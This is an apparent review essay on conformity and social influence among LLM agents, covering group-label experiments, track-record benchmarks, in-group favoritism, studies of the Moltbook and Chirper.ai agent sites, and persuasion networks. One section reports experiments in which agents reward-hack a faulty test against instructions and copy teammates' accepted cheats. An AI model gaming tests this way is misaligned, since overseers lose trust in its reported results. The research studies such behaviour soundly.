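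With group labels, the effect of the ally depended on which group it belonged to.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the in-group | Ally from the out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An outsider who gave the right answer made the models more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. This may be because a single Green answer in a list of Blue ones draws attention to the group labels. Conformity also rose, from 17.4% to 20.0%, when the outsider was human and the majority were AI assistants. A human reviewer who objects to a mistake shared by several AI reviewers might therefore have less influence than one would hope, at least on small models that answer without reasoning.

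When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity without labels or allies fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity averaged 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, neither significantly different from 6.7%. Allies also mostly stopped backfiring. An in-group ally still reduced conformity to an out-group majority, to 3.9%, but this moved the models toward the right answer.

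Reasoning shrank the gap in conformity between the model's own color and the other color from 12 points to 3, but did not eliminate it. Conformity was still 8.0% for the model's own color and 4.8% for the other, and both rates differed significantly from the rate without labels. The models' explanations may also leave out the cue that affected their answers, as in Hu and Qu's experiment.

A label can also suggest that someone is trustworthy. In another test, the prompt said whether the other participants were certified as safe but did not tell the model its own status. Conformity was 19.6% when the wrong majority was certified and 6.2% when it was not, even though certification was as irrelevant to most of the questions as the colors were.

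### Learning from past answers

Instead of attaching a label, researchers can show a model how its partners answered earlier questions. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, did this in a benchmark called BenchForm. It contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or an understanding of language. The researchers tested 11 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all released by 2024. Six other agents always answered first, in one of several patterns:

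- **Wrong Guidance:** there is one question, and the six agents give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the agents answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the final one.
- **Doubt:** the agents answer several earlier questions incorrectly, then give the right answer to the final one.

The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly alone but then got wrong. It covers the largest model in each series.

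| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

In the Doubt results, the model got the answer wrong even though both the agents and the model on its own had it right. Weng and colleagues conclude that models develop doubt more readily than trust. That holds for three of the five models, but GPT-4o was affected more by Trust, and Qwen2 72B was affected about equally by both.

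The models weren't told which earlier answers were right, so they could judge the agents' reliability only by working out the earlier questions themselves. The results may have other explanations. Llama 3 70B gave up 14.7% of its correct answers with no history, 33.9% after one earlier round in which the agents had been right, and 44.4% after five such rounds. The first round accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase, though one correct answer is little evidence of reliability. Perhaps any earlier exchange makes the model more inclined to go along with the group. In the Doubt condition, a prompt full of wrong answers may make a model worse at answering questions.

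Having six new agents answer the final question would help test whether models trust or doubt particular agents. If they do, the history should matter much less once those agents are replaced.

Another experiment suggests that small models judge partners mainly by what they are saying now and make little use of their record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model saw five rounds in which one partner was always right and another always wrong. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer correctly with this history, then reversed the partners' roles in the final round. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. On math problems where the partners gave only their answers, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, a difference of about four questions, while Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. When the partners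 also explained their reasoning, the reversal changed accuracy by about five points at most.

Zhou and colleagues got models to use the history by splitting the task into two steps. The model first received only the earlier rounds and summarized how reliable each partner was. It then received this summary with the new question and the partners' new answers. Even without training, this raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. Larger models also benefited. In a test where three of four partners argued for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% with only the current answers and 97.8% with the two-step method, though on only 90 questions. When the researchers reversed the partners' reliability, its accuracy dropped by more than 40%.

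### A partner who always agreed

How often a partner has agreed with a model is different from how often it has been right. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied agreement using a benchmark called KAIROS. They tested three small Qwen 2.5 models (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and two small Llama models (3 and 8 billion). The prompt described a quiz in which other agents had given the same answer as the model in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of earlier rounds. The researchers call this percentage the trust level, although it measures rapport more than reliability. In the current round, the agents either supported the model's original answer or opposed it.

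Qwen 14B was more easily persuaded by agents that had agreed with it before. When agents proposed a plausible wrong answer, it kept 54.0% of its correct answers if they had always agreed with it and 67.5% if they never had.

This could also have helped the model accept corrections. In one condition, the opposing agents gave the right answer whenever the model had been wrong, and an implausible wrong answer whenever it had been right. Raising past agreement from 0% to 100% had two effects on Qwen 14B:

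- The share of its mistakes that it corrected rose from 67.1% to 72.5%.
- The share of its correct answers that it kept fell from 73.6% to 51.2%.

If p is the share of questions the model gets right alone, the extra trust improves its overall accuracy only when

5.4 × (1 − p) > 22.4 × p

This requires p to be below about 0.19, so trusting agreeable partners would have helped only if the model had initially been wrong about four times out of five.

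Friends often see things similarly, and agents with similar values rated each other as closer in the experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues. Agreement between agents in KAIROS resembles friendship in this way, but an agent can agree with another throughout a quiz without having any relationship with it.

### Why agents favor their group

People also treat members of their own group better, and researchers have reported the same of LLM agents. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examined what this favoritism depends on in 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the most important tests with three Claude models.

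In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Its memory recorded who had given what to whom. Afterwards, each agent made a separate decision between two candidates, and Chen measured

favoritism = points given to the in-group candidate − points given to the out-group candidate

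When agents had no history and could not keep any points for themselves, a group label alone produced a median favoritism of about 6 points in the 12 models that clearly reacted to it. When Chen let them keep points, this fell to about 2. In one model, more than half of the decisions gave everything to one candidate, but removing only the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25%. Models seem more likely to treat the label as the point of the exercise when nothing is at stake.

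When agents could keep points, their history affected favoritism more than the group label did. History added about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents also favored strangers with their group's label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows the resulting favoritism for five of the models. A negative number means that agents gave more to the other group.

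| Model | Each group had favored itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Agents with no history of favoritism showed little of it, and all 18 models favored the other group if their own group had favored it. Chen concludes that group favoritism is conformity to observed behavior, not a fixed preference for one's own side. This makes it a form of social influence through what others did rather than what they said.

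The last column of the table shows a case in which each group had generally favored itself, but the in-group candidate had given the agent almost nothing and the out-group candidate had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favored the out-group candidate, while the four weakest still favored their own group. An individual's reputation can therefore outweigh a group label, at least in models that can keep track of it.

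Some of what looks like conformity may be repayment. If each group favors itself, an agent has received more points from its own group and might be giving more in return. It could not be repaying strangers, who have given it nothing, but it might favor those who share a label with the agents that gave it points.

A model's own tendencies can look like a social norm. In the live simulations, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions. All eight agents ran on the same model, so each saw the others sharing equally. But the model copied favoritism when it was given an invented history of it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, while Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favoritism toward its own.

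The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction, since each figure comes from four to eight groups of agents. Rewriting the instructions as plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed the effect with every wording. The experiment measured gifts, and an agent that gives a teammate more points may not accept the teammate's opinions.

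### When following is sensible

Deferring to a partner is not a bias in itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers. We are right with probability q, our partner is right with probability r, and our mistakes are unrelated. If we disagree, the probability that the partner is right is

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)]

If we are right 70% of the time and our partner 90%, the partner is right in about 79% of our disagreements. If both of us are right 70% of the time, we are equally likely to be right when we disagree. So it makes sense to follow a partner who is more reliable than we are on this kind of question, and a track record is one of the few ways to identify one.

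By this standard, some of the behavior that BenchForm counts as conformity may be reasonable. A common rule of thumb is to estimate reliability as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s correct answers in n attempts. Five correct answers out of five give 86%, so a model that is right less often than that should usually defer, and will be misled when the partners make their first mistake. If the partners have been wrong five times out of five, their support for an answer is a reason to doubt it. The Trust and Doubt conditions therefore test models when a reasonable policy fails. To judge the policy, we would need to include all the rounds in which following the partners was right.

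The KAIROS result is harder to defend. A partner that has always given the same answers as us has been right exactly as often as we have. That makes it a better source than one that always disagreed, but gives us no reason to trust its next answer more than our own. If several such partners agree with one another, their answer deserves more weight, but only if they reached it independently.

Group membership can be informative too. Spears (2021) argues in *Social Influence and Group Identity* that deferring to a group's expertise is rational when that expertise is relevant to the topic. He describes a theory in which people treat members of their own group as valid sources because they expect to see the world the same way. On this view, people influenced by their group may not be merely complying. For example, a psychology student unsure how to interpret an experiment has good reason to ask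 other psychology students.

The Blue and Green labels provide no such reason. They are arbitrary and the questions have right answers, so any difference in how the models treat the two groups is a bias. One could even argue that models should listen less to their own family, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Agreement among seven of them may be little better evidence than one model's answer. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 3 models gained little from a strong partner when it was Gemini 3 Flash, probably because it had the same knowledge. Yet the models in Soffer and colleagues' study followed their own family more than twice as often as they followed GPT models.

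The experiment used only wrong majorities, on questions the model could already answer, so following the group could only do harm. The same favoritism would sometimes help if the group was right and the model was not. It would still be a bias, because it would lead to the right answer only by chance.

For a question of taste, such as which club to join, r has no clear meaning. A partner with similar tastes may be a good guide to what we would enjoy, and wanting to be with our group can itself be a reason to join, so an agent that follows its group into the anime club hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

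### A teammate with a good record may not be a friend

Group membership and reliability don't explain Fatima's choice in the Activity Fair very well. All eight students attend the same high school, so that can't explain why Fatima leaned toward anime and Aaliyah didn't. Yi, the best friend Fatima may have followed, doesn't know much about anime. Lorenzo, who was starting the anime club, would have been a more reliable source on it.

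A group label applies to all members, including those the agent has never met, whereas friendship is a tie to one particular agent and usually involves a shared past, some mutual liking, and an expectation of meeting again. Spears notes that social psychologists likewise distinguish liking someone personally from being drawn to them as a fellow group member.

Chen's experiment shows that LLM agents can shift their preference to a new group while still favoring old partners who treated them well. After agents moved to a new group, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. But five of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, kept favoring the old partners who had treated them well. Others, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, switched their generosity entirely to the new group.

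Something similar happened when two members of an agent's own group turned against it while the rest went along. The agent's stated identification with the group became negative in every model. It recovered most when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the two offenders, but in the stronger models the victim still gave those two almost nothing.

A good quiz record also differs from friendship because it indicates whether a partner is likely to be right, and a rival can have an excellent record. Being treated generously for ten rounds, as in Chen's experiment, comes closer to friendship than either a color or a quiz score, but the same description would fit a good business partner.

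Some evidence suggests that people conform more among real friends. Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019), a teaching handout, lists a 1984 experiment by Williams and Sogon that used existing groups of friends and found more conformity than Asch had. But comparing experiments three decades apart is risky. The same handout lists two studies by Larsen from the 1970s, one that found less conformity than Asch and one that found about the same. Friends also share a group and a history, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of friendship.

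An experimenter could separate the effect of friendship from those of group membership and track record by putting an LLM agent's best friend in Group Green and a stranger in the agent's own Group Blue, or by giving the friend a worse quiz record than the stranger. If the agent still followed the friend more often when both said the same thing, group membership could not be the reason in the first setup, and the quiz record could not be the reason in the second.

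## Do agents change one another over long periods and in open networks?

In most experiments so far, agents exchanged a few messages under a researcher's control. Friendships take longer to form, and influence might too. Since 2023, large numbers of agents have met on public websites, where they choose what to read and whom to answer. Studies of these sites disagree about whether agents change one another, but controlled experiments from 2026 found that some behavior spreads within a few rounds.

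### Two studies of Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. People register their agents and give them a personality, and the agents' software activates them every few hours to read, post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analyzed the 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments made up to February 8. They represented the meaning of each post as a vector and ran three tests of whether agents changed.

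The first test compared the average of the first half of each agent's posts with the average of the second half. Most agents drifted only modestly and in no common direction. They were as likely to move away from the site's average post as toward it.

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers then took each block of ten posts and checked whether the agent's next ten moved toward its best-rated posts and away from its worst-rated ones. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the ratings at random, so the agents do not seem to have learned from votes.

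The third test is the closest to social influence. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the researchers calculated

change = similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to that post − similarity of its previous 20 posts to it

The changes centered on zero and were similar to those for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

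The third test deals with homophily fairly well. If an agent comments on posts that resemble its own, the resemblance exists both before and after the comment, so the subtraction removes it. But the test could easily miss a small influence. For example, an agent might read a post about bees and then write one about bees itself. If that post has a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the agent's other 19 posts stay the same, the average rises by only 0.03. The test also suits only prolific agents, and the average author wrote about seven posts. And if agents tend to comment on whatever they have just been writing about, their similarity to the post would fall afterward anyway, which could hide some influence.

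*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on the same site until the end of February and reached a different conclusion. It reports that agents respond strongly to upvotes, develop local norms and pass on hostility.

Their evidence on upvotes has two parts. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and counted how many of its posts came later. The share was about 60% among the agents with the highest total score and fell to about 35% in the middle of the ranking. But if the best post fell at a random place among an agent's n posts, the expected share of later posts would be

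(n − 1) / 2n

which is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten. The low shares may therefore just reflect agents that posted little. Shares above 50% do need an explanation, but an agent that keeps posting after a success also collects more votes, so a high total score may be the result of posting more rather than a sign of sensitivity to rewards.

The second part compared each agent's posts with its persona. The average similarity fell from 0.345 before the agent's most popular post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents showed a decline. However, this part had no comparison with a random date, and Feng and colleagues also found that agents' activity generally drifted away from their personas during their first week. We would therefore expect some decline even without upvotes.

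The two studies also cover different periods. On February 9, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents published 356,389 posts in a standard format for trading a token. Such posts make up 57% of all posts in MoltNet. An agent that joined in would seem to have abandoned its persona. It may have been copying other agents, or its owner may have told it to trade.

The local norms are real patterns, but they may not come from influence. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for recurring kinds of posts in 189 communities and found at least one clear pattern in 69% of them. Agents with similar instructions could produce such patterns without reading one another's posts. Also, 86% of agents took part in only one community, so there are few chances to see whether agents adapt when they move to another.

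Responses to the token craze are better evidence that agents react to what others do, but they don't show that agents are changed by it. Of 886 posts about the craze in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints.

Hostility was more common in threads that began with it. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile first comment, 25.9% were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. When an agent replies, its prompt probably includes the earlier hostility, so influence is plausible. But a divisive topic could also provoke both the initial and later hostility, and most hostile comments received no reply.

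### Who was posting?

People could control what the agents on Moltbook wrote, which makes the results of both studies harder to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Two agents run by the same person may write similar things without influencing each other. An owner who dictates an agent's posts can also hide the effect of what the agent has read.

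To estimate how common this was, the study used the regular schedule on which agents wake up. It measured how irregular the gaps between an agent's posts were:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the study counts as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which it counts as a sign of human influence, and the rest were unclear.

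These percentages are rough because an agent may wake up on schedule and decide not to post, and because the site was offline for about 44 hours. If the calculation included the outage, an agent that posts every four hours, with ten normal gaps and one gap of 44 hours, would score about 1.5 even though nobody had interfered with it. As a check, the study looked at which agents came back first after the outage, when owners had to reconnect them by hand, and found that they were mostly the irregular ones. This fits the theory that people were directing them, but it could also mean that their owners were paying more attention.

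Automated spam is another problem. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in this study's data, and two accounts wrote 18% of those in Li and colleagues' data. Such comments provide little evidence about whether an ordinary agent learns from a conversation.

Agents on Moltbook also had few relationships through which they could influence one another. In MoltNet, only 2.9% of pairs that interacted had commented on each other's content, and only 0.5% of conversations went beyond direct replies to a post. The finding of no influence may therefore apply more to brief contact between strangers than to friendships.

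### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, offers a longer record with less human interference. People write a short description of an agent, which then posts and follows others on its own. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 7 million English posts that 32,000 agents made between April 2023 and May 2024.

Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent whose posts at the time were similar to their own as to follow a random agent. Because this similarity existed before the connection, it is evidence of homophily.

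Hashemi and Macy then compared connected agents according to how long they had been connected. The agents' similarity was about six times as high after a year as at the beginning. The same pattern appeared among 4,805 agents that had no description, so matching personas can't be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but call their work descriptive rather than causal.

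The study did not compare connected agents with unconnected ones. If all posts on the site became more alike, connected agents' posts would too, even without the agents influencing one another. The study gives some reason to suspect this, because software for detecting AI-written text recognized the posts more easily as time passed. Agents could also unfollow one another, so the connections that lasted a year may have been those between agents that were already becoming more similar.

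The underlying language model is a likely source of such general changes, because a new model could change the style of thousands of agents at once. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), all agents on the site ran on ChatGPT at the time. The site changed models around July 2023 and used several variants over the following year.

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) used data from the same site and separated the two processes more carefully. A language model rated each agent's posts every week from 0 (masculine-coded language) to 100 (feminine-coded). After filtering, the sample had about 20,000 agents.

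To measure homophily, the tendency to connect with similar agents, the researchers modeled which new connections formed. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new connection by 17.5%. Between weeks 17 and 32, agents were slightly more likely to follow those with different scores, but near the end of the year they were again more likely to follow those with similar scores.

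To measure influence, they modeled each agent's weekly change in score:

ΔX<sub>it</sub> = φX<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γN<sub>i,t−1</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here X is the score of agent i in week t, and N is the average score of the agents it follows. The term φ captures an agent's return to its usual style, α its lasting characteristics, τ anything that affected all agents that week, and ε the remaining variation. The term γ is the influence of others, and if it is positive, an agent's language moves toward that of the agents it follows.

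The estimate was close to zero or too uncertain to interpret early in the year, positive from week 33 to week 48, and uncertain again in the last weeks. A second version of the model gave consistent results. It used instrumental variables to reduce the effect of agents choosing to follow similar agents.

This is the best evidence of influence from either site. The term α controls for stable similarity, and τ controls for changes that affect everyone equally, including most effects of a new language model. Neither controls for a change that affects only part of the network, such as a topic that becomes popular among a group of agents that follow one another. The measured effect was also modest, and it concerns how agents write rather than what they decide.

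The table summarizes which alternative explanations each study could exclude.

| Study | Evidence on influence | Homophily | Shared model or prompts | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Moltbook | No change after commenting | Mostly excluded | Changes across the site mostly excluded | Not excluded |
| Feng and colleagues, Moltbook | Changes after upvotes, local norms, hostile threads | Not excluded for norms and threads | Not excluded | Not excluded |
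| Hashemi and Macy, Chirper.ai | Similarity grows with time connected | Partly excluded | Not excluded | Mostly excluded after setup |
| Fadaei and colleagues, Chirper.ai | Language moves toward that of followed agents in some weeks | Partly excluded | Changes affecting all agents excluded | Mostly excluded after setup |

### Partial agreement and new partners

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding which agents meet. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two simulations, one about a planned waste incinerator and one set in a café.

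In the first, 30 residents discussed the incinerator. Their positions were measured on a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection). Ten residents started at 1, ten at 4 (neutral) and ten at 7. A new resident then argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-4o.

Without any persuasion, neutral residents moved 0.69 points toward the environmental side when they talked to no one and 0.66 points when they talked only among themselves. This shift apparently comes from the model. Factual environmental arguments raised it to 1.70 points, so only about one point of that is due to the arguments. Emotional economic arguments lowered it to 0.19 points. Those residents still ended up slightly on the environmental side, so without the no-persuasion baseline, the economic arguments would seem to have failed or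 even backfired.

In a separate set of interviews, eight of the ten environmental advocates had moved from 7 to 6 after the emotional economic arguments. They acknowledged the need for jobs but rated their trust in the speaker at only 3 out of 7. One called the speaker's concerns "valid and important" but criticized the confrontational tone. An agent can apparently accept part of an argument from someone it says it distrusts.

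The evidence for this is weaker than for the shifts in the neutral group, because the interviews come from one group of 30 agents. An agent that starts at 7 can only move down, and residents who talked to no one changed their positions by an average of 0.84 points, so some of the eight might have answered 6 anyway.

The café simulation followed ten agents through 75 steps. Mason, who worked there, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps. They exchanged 25 messages in the last 25 steps, more than any other pair. They kept discussing how the people in the café could coordinate, with Mason proposing shared frameworks and Jonas objecting that too much structure might get in the way.

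Frequent contact can therefore develop without agreement, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of influence. But this was a single run, and another might well produce a different pair or none. A researcher also joined the conversations and introduced a confrontation just before the two began to talk. The pair may then have kept talking because each new message filled their memories with more about each other.

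### Persuasion through a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examines whether agents pass on someone else's arguments. Its networks had 18 to 42 agents, connected like groups of real Twitter users. Either one agent argued for a policy statement or two argued opposite sides of it. The other agents could post, comment, repost or follow. The experiment used four models, 55 statements and five networks, with 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

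After every round, the researchers asked each agent for its position on a seven-point scale. Instead of taking its answer, they used the probability p<sub>k</sub> that the model gave to each option k:

belief = Σ p<sub>k</sub>(k − 1) / 6

The result lies between 0 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favor). An agent that gives equal probability to options 5 and 6 has a belief of 0.75.

With one persuader, average beliefs generally moved toward its side. With two opposing persuaders, average beliefs ended up close to the answer the model gave without any persona or conversation. Competition thus seems to let the model's own preference determine where beliefs end up. But every run had at least one persuader, so we do not know how far beliefs would have drifted toward that preference without one.

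When there were two opposing persuaders, agents that saw more of one side's messages moved further toward that side. Over a whole run, messages in favor shifted agents by a total of about 0.16 to 0.26, depending on the model, and messages against shifted them by about 0.22 to 0.32. Arguments relayed by other agents had less effect. For the side against, they produced a total shift of 0.015 to 0.053.

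With one persuader, agents' beliefs changed, but the number of messages barely predicted how much. Perhaps the first few messages had most of the effect. The program also rewrote each agent's persona to match its latest belief, so a small shift became part of the agent's instructions for the next round.

These estimates do not fully separate influence from homophily. The researchers set each agent's starting beliefs according to its position in the network, so agents near a persuader already leaned toward its view. They describe the results as associations rather than causal effects.

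The experiment is especially useful for interpreting Moltbook because it recorded agents' beliefs as well as their posts. Agents' measured beliefs often changed substantially, but they explicitly reversed their position in only 0.18% of messages and softened it in 12.4%. A study of posts alone would have missed much of the change in beliefs.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

The largest effects come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating.

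In the network experiment, each of 256 agents saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among those with none.

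Homophily in the usual sense cannot explain this, because Vaid assigned the neighbors and all the agents ran on the same model. But of the cheaters' positions, Vaid controlled only that of the planted one. After that, whether an agent had a cheating neighbor depended on how cheating had already spread, and on anything that made cheating more common in some networks than in others.

The problem itself was one such factor. The numbers of submissions suggest that eight of the 12 networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. The difference between 44% and 2% may therefore overstate the effect of a cheating neighbor.

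Experiments that planted a cheat in a shared record of teammates' work give cleaner evidence. With the model used in the networks, one cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96%. With GPT-4.1, cheating rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect again depended heavily on the listener's model.

Much of this influence came from the content the agents saw, as in Hu and Qu's experiments with unattributed answers. When Vaid showed some agents a working cheat as unattributed code, cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. Saying that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, but 72 of 84 also copied it when told it was their own earlier attempt. The content was unusually useful here, since it showed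 how to pass a test that honest work could not pass.

Approval also affected how often agents cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. With no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, regardless of who had cheated before.

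### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Li and colleagues measured the average meaning of many posts, while Vaid recorded whether an agent broke a rule. An agent could change its mind about a policy and still write about it in much the same words. *Belief Cascades* supports this explanation, since it found changes in belief that agents rarely expressed. But it still measured belief by the positions agents stated, and no study has compared writing style with an actual choice after the same contact.

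Memory is the most directly tested explanation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So influence can largely disappear when the original conversation is no longer in the prompt. On Moltbook, a comment might affect an agent's next sentence but not its posts two days later.

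The other agent's work was also much more prominent in Vaid's experiments than a post is on Moltbook, where it is one of many in a feed. In the experiments, the work concerned the same task and was in a record that the agent could consult before submitting. Vaid showed that the number of cheats and their labels matter, but did not vary how prominent a particular teammate was. None of these studies varied closeness. On Chirper.ai, about 43% of follow connections were mutual, but following an agent is a weak sign of friendship.

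Length of contact could explain why influence on Chirper.ai appeared mainly after week 32, while the first Moltbook study covered only 12 days. Long contact can't be necessary for every kind of influence, since cheating spread within a few rounds. No experiment varied how long agents were in contact, so the late effect on Chirper.ai could also reflect a change in the site or its models.

| Possible explanation | Has anyone tested it? |
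|---|---|
| Writing style changes less than choices | Partly: *Belief Cascades* compared posts with stated positions |
| Influence fades without persistent memory | Yes, for cheating on a second problem |
| Prominent partners have more influence | Partly: Vaid varied the number and labels of cheats, but not closeness |
| Influence needs long contact | No, only observational data |

A site like Chirper.ai could randomize its feeds, as Facebook did in the experiments with human users, to test all of these explanations except the one about prominent partners. For each agent, the site would pick two others that the agent does not yet follow and show it posts from only one of them, for either a week or six months. The site would erase these posts from half the agents' memories every night. Researchers could then compare how far each agent moved toward each of the two others in its writing, its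 stated opinions and a choice such as which community to join.

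## Do these agents respond to others as people do, or act out a familiar story?

Stories about a student joining a club because of a crush are common, and LLMs learn from many stories. When Yi picks the anime club in the Activity Fair, the model may be reproducing how people respond to someone they like, or it may be writing the ending that her persona suggests. Researchers have approached this problem by giving agents the same tasks as people and checking how much a simulation's result depends on its instructions and underlying model.

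### Changing a belief after seeing what others think

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated a human experiment with 12 open-weight models. In the original, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much they believed a statement about a political topic. They then saw the ratings of several others, could change their own, and chose whom to follow. The researchers gave the models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants and showed each "digital twin" what its human counterpart had seen. Three rounds per participant produced 1,023 comparisons.

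They measured social influence as the correlation between two differences:

- the peers' average rating − the first rating
- the second rating − the first rating

The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55, while the twelfth, Qwen3 4B, had a correlation of −0.02. The difference from people was statistically significant for eight of the 11. On average, the models also changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues conclude that LLMs are more conformist than people.

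The correlation can be high even without conformity, because the first rating appears in both differences. Suppose someone rates a statement at random twice and never looks at the ratings of four equally random peers. A low first rating will probably be below both the peers' average and the second rating, so the correlation will still be about 0.6. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more variable, although the prompt included each twin's first rating. The models' higher scores could therefore reflect less stable answers as well as more conformity. Having the twins rate each statement twice without seeing any peers' ratings would help separate the two.

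The prompt may also have encouraged the model to change its opinion. It told the model to consider its neighbors' opinions and to give a reason "explaining your update", which suggests that an update was expected.

When choosing whom to follow, people picked others whose ratings differed from their own first rating by 0.95 points on average. Seven of the nine models that completed this step picked peers whose ratings were further from their own. Yet the average ratings of the peers they followed correlated strongly with those of the peers people followed. So a model can choose much the same peers as a person without the same preference for similar views. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar result in repeated social dilemmas, where agents resembled people at the group level but not at the individual level.

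Models sometimes conform less than people do. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the six models that could correctly answer at least 70% of the questions on their own followed a wrong majority in 10.4% of cases, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's study.

### How many others it takes

Another way to compare agents with people is to ask how much company they need before they adopt something new. An adoption threshold is the smallest share of others who must have adopted it first. If others' adoption adds value in proportion to their share, then

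threshold = (value of the current option − value of the new option's features) / value added if everyone else adopts

Suppose Mara values her current messaging app at 5 points and a new app's features at 3. She would gain another 4 points if all her friends used the new app. She switches once half of them have, because (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5. The table compares her with two agents that have lower thresholds for different reasons.

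| | Current app | New app's features | Value if all friends switch | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| Agent that cares more about its friends' choices | 5 | 3 | 8 | 25% |
| Agent that likes the new app more | 5 | 4 | 4 | 25% |

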